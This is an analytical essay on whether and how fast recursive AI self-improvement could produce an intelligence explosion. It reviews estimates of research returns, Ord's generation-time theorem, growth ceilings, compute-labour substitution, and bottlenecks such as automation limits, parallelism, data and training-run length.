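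The historical estimates come from years when the supply of computation was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues point out that this probably makes r look too high. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains when developers train with a lot of computation and fairly small ones when they don't. If the estimates credit researchers with progress that extra chips made possible, r would be lower in an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a standard adjustment for the computation that experiments need would bring all their estimates below 1.

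The estimates of r could also be too low, because most of them cover only the main training run and leave out gains from later tuning or from giving a model better tools. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited, but still think the evidence, on balance, suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. That seems a little stronger than the estimates justify. They make an r above 1 quite plausible, but the estimate for the domain with the best data is just below 1, and growing computation probably makes the other estimates too high.

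### More researchers or better ones

The model is simplest when better software means running more copies of the same AI researcher, because labour is then exactly proportional to A, as Chan and colleagues note. But most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a system of a given ability. Gains in training efficiency bring more capable systems instead of more copies. To get the same equation in this case, Chan and colleagues must assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

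Ord says the version with more copies does not describe an intelligence explosion, and suggests calling it a "labour explosion". He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound. AI systems could choose to work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive than becoming cheaper, so this extra option should not slow them down.

Tadepalli is more worried that, in Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

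Tadepalli separates AI's efficiency, which is how much work it gets out of each unit of computation on tasks it can already do, from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Extra efficiency is of limited use if people still have to do some essential task, as is extra capability if a fixed number of AI workers must cover more and more tasks.

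For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates how quickly developers have cut the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. The main evidence is the falling cost of achieving a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates based on training, this evidence implies that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of 1.07. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, although its interval also reaches below 1.

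| What improved | Central estimate of r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.32 | not given | Bloom and colleagues, as given by Epoch AI |
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
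| Efficiency of AI on a fixed task | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the ranges are meant to span the published evidence and the model leaves out some possible obstacles. The more useful result is that much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, so AI companies could do a lot to settle the question by measuring it properly.

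### Ten times faster in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, work through an example of how quickly progress would accelerate if r is above 1. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

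The calculation starts from a recent estimate that software progress alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After that first doubling, the second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. The ninth takes only about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then, software is 512 times better than at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

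The starting pace matters a lot. If software improved only threefold a year, as Ho and Whitfill assume for language models, the first doubling would take about 7.6 months, and progress would take about 29 months to become ten times faster. But the example begins at today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers first join the few thousand people now doing the work.

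The λ of 1.40 is a problem, because duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, as if each new researcher made all the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately with precision, and hope that their ratio is more reliable.

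That hope may be reasonable for deciding whether progress accelerates, which depends only on the ratio. But how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table below keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and varies the exponents. The first three rows have the same r.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten times today's pace after | Blow-up after |
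|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months | 49 months |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 115% | never | never |

With strong duplication, the same returns to research effort give a tenfold speed-up in nearly four years instead of a year and a half. That would still be extraordinary, but governments and companies would have much longer to react. In the last row, where r has the value from chess, software still improves a thousandfold, but this takes about seven and a half years, and each doubling is slower than the last.

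The final column comes from adding up the whole series. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, then infinitely many of them take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, software therefore becomes infinitely good less than two months after it reaches ten times today's pace. The twentieth doubling, just before that point, would take less than a day.

This can't happen, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will. He compares it to singularities in physics, which are often a sign that a model has left something out and that some other effect must take over before that point. An equation that reaches infinity in finite time could still be accurate for a while, just as exponential growth can describe the early spread of a population that later runs out of food.

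It is harder to know how long that period would last. Economists have tested Jones's equation on inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but here it has to cover growth of several hundred per cent. The equation also implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost instantly, even though some discoveries have to wait for others and experiments take time to run. It could therefore start to fail well before the seventeenth month. In the example, the third doubling already takes less than the roughly three months developers now need to train a leading model.

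## How long each round takes, and where growth ends

In the growth equation, research is continuous, and each improvement immediately speeds up work on the next. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because developers must finish a model before it can help build its successor. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He argues that whether growth blows up in finite time depends mostly on how fast the generation time shrinks, and much less on how much each round achieves.

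### Computers that design faster computers

Ord takes his simplest example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then AIs running on those computers take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the computers become infinitely fast after four years.

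The original model was less abrupt. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that doubling the number of computer scientists, human or artificial, would make it halve every two. A fixed yearly budget would then buy more artificial scientists each year as they got cheaper. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, blow-up would come after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so a hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long.

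Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite. He called infinity "a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He mainly doubted that the cost of computing would keep falling, because it had done so only as new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, replaced old ones.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, then decided this was too optimistic because discoveries often make earlier ones obsolete. With weaker feedback, he found that growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but becomes infinite in a finite time if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. The squared relationship is plausible, since it follows if the power of each computer and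 the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge.

The same contrast appears when growth is measured in rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years and the machines of round n are n times as fast as the first ones. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their total length grows without limit, but so slowly that a million rounds take about 29 years. If the machines of round n are instead n² times as fast, all the rounds together take only about 3.3 years.

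### Growth between exponential and infinite

In the growth equation, any progress that is faster than exponential also blows up. That is a peculiarity of equations that raise A, the level of technology, to a fixed power. Ord gives a counterexample:

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate of A is log A, so it keeps rising as A rises. The growth rate of A is also the rate at which log A increases, so log A increases at a rate equal to its own value. Log A therefore grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If log A doubles every year and A starts at 10, A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years A has more than a thousand digits, but it remains finite at all times.

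When dA/dt = f(A), each small gain in A takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time A takes to become infinite. If the total is finite, A blows up after that much time. The total is finite when f(A) is A² and infinite, though only just, when f(A) is A log A. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that raising the logarithmic factor to any power above 1 makes the total finite again.

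The table uses Moravec's equations. In each row, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| dA/dt | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Blow-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 148 | never |
| A^1.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 years |
| A × (1 + log A) | 595 | about 10^64 | never |
| A² | – | – | 1 year |

After five years, the equation with the logarithm gives a value more than 10^60 times as large as the A^1.1 equation does, although only the A^1.1 equation ever blows up. With an exponent of 1.001, blow-up would take a thousand years. Whether a curve blows up is therefore a poor guide to how fast progress would be in the years people care about.

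Ord thinks the logarithm could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, records a similar argument from Kurzweil that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it serves but only slightly increases its value to each of them. Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily prevent this. He would treat such growth as a minor case if research really were a smooth process.

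### Ord's theorem

When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it produces a howl that seems to grow continuously. If the two were 30 metres apart, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume would rise in steps. AI development also proceeds in rounds, but these last months, so developers can't ignore them the way physicists can usually ignore such short steps.

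Let A₀ be the starting level of ability and Aₙ the level after n rounds. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n. If every round takes the same time, blow-up is impossible however much each round achieves, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. For blow-up, the rounds have to get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition:

A grows to infinity in finite time if and only if T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and the gains A₁ − A₀, A₂ − A₁, A₃ − A₂, … add up to infinity.

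Blow-up requires both conditions. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never pass a certain level, however many rounds there are. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds fit into the finite time T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, and their gains raise A past every level before that time is up.

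Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, round n of the loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in little more than two years. Yet the generation times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

In a much weaker loop, round n might take 1/n^1.01 years and add only 1/n to A. Because of the slightly larger exponent, the round times add up to a finite total, about 100.6 years. The gains 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … add up to infinity, so A does grow to infinity in that time.

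Ord concludes that a tiny difference in how the generation time shrinks can outweigh a huge difference in what each round achieves. That is right about blow-up, but a poor guide for anyone living through the process. After fifty years, the feeble loop would have completed more than 10^29 rounds and added less than 70 to A, while in the other loop A would have become astronomically large in the third year.

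The theorem also implies that shrinking doubling times don't always lead to blow-up. In the smooth model, they do if they shrink by a constant percentage. But suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, but only because more doublings fit into each round. The rounds themselves don't get shorter, so A can't blow up.

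### A shortest possible round

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. Their length varies greatly. Replacing the process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI system might redesign its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects these quick redesigns to stop yielding improvements soon if the model inside stays the same.

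Developers could use more efficient methods to train an equally good model in less time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much using efficiency gains this way would slow acceleration. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before its rate of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double about six times, because the gain from the extra doubling goes entirely into shortening training runs. Acceleration therefore takes roughly 20% longer.

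The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, software blows up after about 5 months without retraining, about 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and about 16 months if it takes 100 days. These calculations support the view that retraining slows an explosion without preventing it, but they set no minimum length for a training run. With a minimum, there would be no blow-up.

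Growth can still be very fast if rounds have a minimum length. If each round took a week and doubled A, A would grow more than four-quadrillion-fold in a year. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerously fast on its own.

If each round multiplies A by the same factor and there is a shortest possible round, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

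- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and A doubles at a steady rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI does more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Machine-speed exponential.** The rounds are as short as they can get, and A doubles at a new, much faster steady rate.
- **Plateau.** A approaches a ceiling and growth slows down.

Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum round length, A becomes infinite after exactly ten years. With a minimum of one month, the minimum takes effect after 24 rounds, a little over nine years in, when A is about 17 million times its starting level. At the ten-year mark, A is about nine billion times its starting level and still doubling every month. The smooth curve, which ignores the minimum, therefore tracks growth closely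 for about nine years but fails completely by the end of the tenth.

People in the acceleration phase would find it hard to tell which curve they were on. Suppose A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value, but if the pattern continued it would never blow up. Ord points out that blow-up depends on the entire curve, so measuring a limited stretch can't confirm it or rule it out. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which are at least easier to measure than intelligence.

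### What is exploding?

Ord's "labour explosion" is only a growing number of copies, and he says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff suggested that two experts sharing one head would achieve more than two sharing a room. People share ideas mostly through speech, which is slow, but the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science. If this conjecture is right, counting copies understates what an intelligence explosion would do.

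To model intelligence itself, researchers have to measure it, and they don't agree on what to measure. AI developers usually report the share of test tasks that a system gets right. Ord contrasts this with the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. A system that had learned a million skills from an enormous amount of data would score well on the tests but perhaps poorly by Chollet's standard.

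Even people who agreed on how to rank AI systems could disagree about how far apart they are. In chess, the Elo rating of the best programs has risen roughly in a straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that AI is improving "exponentially" means little without specifying the scale.

Whether a quantity becomes infinite by some date depends less on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity passes every finite level before that date, so does its logarithm, so the Elo rating and the odds would become infinite on the same day. Two scales can disagree when one has a maximum and the other does not. Suppose a system gets 99% of its tasks right, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. If the system became perfectly reliable,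 that number would be infinite, though nothing impossible would have happened.

Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of that kind perfectly, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems at lower cost.

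Even unlimited effective compute might not produce general superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that the same methods would work as well on tasks whose answers are hard to score cleanly. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient to produce superintelligence across all domains. AI could therefore improve explosively on the scale that AI companies track but much less in, say, political judgement.

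### Possible ceilings

Writers on the intelligence explosion often assume that it would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and go on to imagine the resulting machines as all-knowing. Ord lists several places where it could stop earlier. From roughly the lowest to the highest, they are:

- **The starting system.** The first self-improving AI may have flaws that prevent it from getting far.
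- **Training data.** Existing data contain little about some skills, especially ones that people can't put into words.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible mind on the same hardware.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Energy and materials.** Our solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion to the others would be slow.
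- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.

In the power-law equations from the growth literature, harder problems slow progress but never stop it, because the same rule applies at every level of A. To get a ceiling, modellers have to add a term that is negligible at first but eventually cancels all further growth. In one scenario Sandberg describes, there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, so knowledge could grow exponentially at first and then level off as the remaining facts became harder to find.

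A shortage of training data may slow AI progress rather than stop it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that developers have improved their data partly by extracting what human experts already know, and that this supply runs out once AI surpasses the experts. AI systems would then have to create better material themselves. This is harder but possible, since it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. If this made every round take 50% longer, each could still be shorter than the last. The argument assumes that the slowdown is about the same in every round. If better data became harder to make at each new level, progress might stop accelerating.

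The physical ceilings are probably much higher. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives rough estimates of how far each source of progress could still raise effective compute:

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | Learning much more efficiently than a human brain |
| Chip technology | 10^6 | The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information |
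| Chip production, on Earth | 10^5 | Solar energy that reaches Earth |
| Chip production, in space | a further 10^9 | The Sun's total output |

Multiplied together, these give a factor of 10^32. The software figure is the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, while training a model of the GPT-6 generation would take about 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds four to ten more orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably did not find the best way to learn. Even if the starting point is right, the result could be a thousand times too high or too low.

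Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a software-driven explosion that used up the full factor of 10^12 would deliver about twelve years of progress at the recent pace. That would be momentous if it happened in one year, but it would not obviously produce anything like a god. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years that much.

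The table uses the earlier example with yearly doublings to compare the effect of the ceiling with that of the curve's shape. It gives the time to reach three ceilings, with and without a one-month minimum for each round.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level | No minimum round | One-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 8.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 10^12 | 9.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 10^32 | 10.0 years | 16.1 years |

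With the lowest ceiling, growth stops while the rounds are still getting shorter, so exponential growth at machine speed never begins. With a ceiling of 10^12, removing the minimum round length puts growth on course to reach infinity in a finite time, which was impossible before, but growth reaches the plateau only about eight months sooner.

The shape of the curve can matter a great deal to the people living through it because it determines how long they have to react. If the rounds never got shorter, reaching 10^12 would take forty years. But machines that reached that ceiling in forty years would be just as capable as machines that reached it in ten. What they could then do, on Earth or beyond it, would depend on how high the ceiling was.

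## What could slow or stop the loop

A self-improvement loop could stall even with high returns and a distant ceiling, because it needs things that better software doesn't supply. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas and data to train models. They may also need people for the parts of the job that machines do badly, and they have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds several of these constraints to a model of the loop. Each might reduce how much a gain in AI capability speeds up later research.

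### Computation for experiments

In its simplest form, the growth equation has one input, research labour. But researchers usually have to test their ideas for better training methods, which takes chips. A software-driven explosion leaves the stock of chips roughly fixed, so if the AI workforce grew a thousandfold, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computation for experiments.

How much a shortage of chips would slow the loop depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with reasoning. A larger or cleverer workforce might choose its experiments better and get answers from smaller ones. But most ideas might still need a test that uses a lot of computing power, and extra researchers would then mostly wait for chips.

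The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computation. If σ is 2, a company uses four times as much computation per employee as before, and spends twice as much on computation for every dollar of wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much computation per employee, so computation takes a smaller share of its budget. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

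The same number determines how total research effort changes when labour grows but computation doesn't. The table shows that effort as a multiple of its starting level, for a laboratory where the two inputs begin with equal weight.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 250,500 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16 |
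| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 2 if the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, fixed computation limits research effort, and growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves.

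They estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They look at how computation per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages, and get a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, computation and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

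But leading models have become much larger, and the experiments needed to improve them may have grown too. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, which replaces computation with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They divide research computation by the computation in a full training run, then multiply by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. For example, if a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computation of one full run. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is compatible with zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

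Both answers come from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation. In the first version, computation was getting much cheaper relative to staff, so companies were shifting towards the cheaper input, as they would if it could stand in for people. In the second, a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive relative to staff, because training runs grew so fast. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something whose relative price is rising probably can't do without it.

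The data are too weak to decide between these versions. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for the split between research and training, from OpenAI in 2024, when research got a third as much computation as training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. That estimate can show how staff numbers responded to prices, but not whether companies chose to run more or fewer experiments.

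The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computation differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes.

A σ just below 1 might not matter much. With equal weights and a σ of 0.89, fixed computation would limit research effort to roughly 300 times its starting level. Whitfill and Wu define an explosion as growth that accelerates without limit, which such a cap rules out. But fitting years of progress into months requires only a large, temporary increase in research effort. A shortage of computation would probably prevent that only if σ were well below 1, as in the second estimate.

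The usual reply, that software progress reduces the compute experiments need, works if small experiments are enough. Eth and Davidson observe that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and they expect that to continue. But if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, this efficiency doesn't help, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a test also lets the full training run accomplish twice as much.

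A better reply is that researchers might learn to extrapolate further from small models. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, the effective number of experiments would grow without new chips.

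### Tasks that resist automation

When each stage of research has to wait for the one before, a stage that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI could do nine weeks of the work but only people can do the remaining week. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take a week, so it could go at most ten times faster. Making the AI's part ten times faster would already speed up the whole project 5.3 times, while making it a hundred times faster would speed it up only 9.2 times.

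Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. In a note from September 2026, he argues that people will still do the "interstitial tasks", which connect the other tasks and are hard to specify. He cites software engineering as a precedent. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and he thinks it is unclear whether users are better off. A moderate speedup is consistent with coding being only part of the work. If it was 40% of the work, making it instant would make the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast.

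This can prevent an intelligence explosion only if the human share stays large. A share of one half limits the speed-up to twofold, but a share of a tenth allows ten years of software progress each year while the speed-up lasts. The share can also shrink, which raises the limit to a hundredfold at 1% and a thousandfold at 0.1%. In Tadepalli's model, each improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If doubling the level of technology halves that share, the limit doubles each time technology does. If halving the share takes four doublings, technology has to improve sixteenfold before the limit doubles.

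Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied this race in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (July 2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite the bottlenecks. This counters the claim that a single hard-to-automate task must always stop the loop. It doesn't establish that automation will be fast enough, and it is weaker support for an explosion from software alone because the analysis includes hardware research. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

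### Limits to working in parallel

Running millions of AI researchers at once is useful only if they can find different things to do. *AgentRxiv* (2025) measured this problem on a small scale, using AI agents that ran experiments and wrote papers on the results. A single automated laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2% accuracy on the test it was trying to improve. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%. The three reached each level of accuracy sooner but used far more resources, partly because they sometimes tested similar ideas before seeing one another's results.

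The result comes from a single test of early 2025 AI systems, so the numbers may not carry over to a large company, though the mechanism probably will. Narayanan points out that researchers who rely on the same few models tend to arrive at similar ideas, and millions of copies of one model might be even more alike. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects more loss and repetition as companies add agents and computation. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, likewise doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

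When researchers duplicate each other's work, adding more of them helps less, but it still helps. In the growth equation, if λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster. A stricter limit applies when discoveries depend on one another. If a result needs twelve experiments, each taking a week and designed using the results of the last, it will take at least twelve weeks, however many researchers there are. The economist Philip Trammell develops a theory of such limits in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) and applies it to AI.

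Faster researchers are a partial remedy. In an essay that the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says that today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. That shortens the thinking between experiments, even where a larger team would not. It doesn't shorten the experiments themselves, so the twelve weeks in the example above remain.

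### Data and real-world feedback

Language models have learned mainly from the internet and from examples that people wrote for them. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress.

Mathematics and programming offer a way round the shortage, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. In the essay that Smith quotes, Patel recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, an OpenAI model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

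Biology gives slower feedback than mathematics. Suppose a system needs a million checked attempts to master a skill. If a proof checker takes one second per attempt, one computer can finish in under twelve days. If each attempt is a cell culture that takes a week to grow, a laboratory that can grow a thousand at once needs about nineteen years. The results would also cost more, and because they would be noisier, the system would learn less from each one.

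AI research seems closer to programming, since an agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the model improves. A critic of Patel's essay objected that this skips the difficult part, choosing a measure of progress that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Another is how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, which tests its ability to learn.

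Patel also addresses where better training data would come from. He and a Princeton student compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main training run than better designs did. The data improved mostly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. That work doesn't require expertise in the subjects the text covers, so an AI system that was good at machine learning could probably do it too.

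This makes it less likely that a shortage of data would stop AI systems from improving at AI research. It is weaker evidence about other abilities. Patel expects advances to spread, as the transformer design did after researchers invented it for translation. But a general learning method still needs something to learn from. If a system's errors of judgement can be found only by using it in the world, some abilities will improve only as fast as experience accumulates. An explosion could then produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians well before superhuman biologists.

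### Long training runs

A leading model can take three months or more to train, according to Chan and colleagues. Progress could still accelerate greatly if developers achieved more in each round. If software now improves threefold a year, it improves about 1.3-fold in a three-month round. To fit ten years of such progress into one year, four rounds would each have to improve software nearly sixteenfold. That much improvement would be hard to achieve in a single round, and researchers would have to plan it without seeing how the next model turned out.

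Developers could instead shorten each training round, either by tuning a finished model further or by using efficiency gains to train faster. On a fixed set of chips, cutting a run from three months to one requires doing the same training with a third of the computation. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, doing this once would use about seven months of efficiency gains that could otherwise have gone into a better model. That time would shrink as AI sped up the research.

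Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit progress, and it is unclear how far the workarounds can go. Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a minimum length for training runs would rule out finite-time blow-up. But training time seems more likely to delay the compression of years of progress into months than to prevent it.

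### Thorstad's case for slowing growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass people. The first, that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, is reasonable if growth has to last until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. It is a weaker objection to a burst of progress that lasts a year or two.

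Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Besides computer chips, his examples include medicine, where an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

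That seems right, but research effort also grows in a self-improvement loop, and the estimates of r don't settle whether it would grow fast enough.

Thorstad's third reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is bottlenecks. He uses an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process, the remaining tenth limits the overall speedup to tenfold. He first concludes that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he writes that one could "halt" an explosion. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim, because a process that reaches the limit stops accelerating but still runs ten times faster than before. Whether the limit lasts depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and there is little evidence either way about that.

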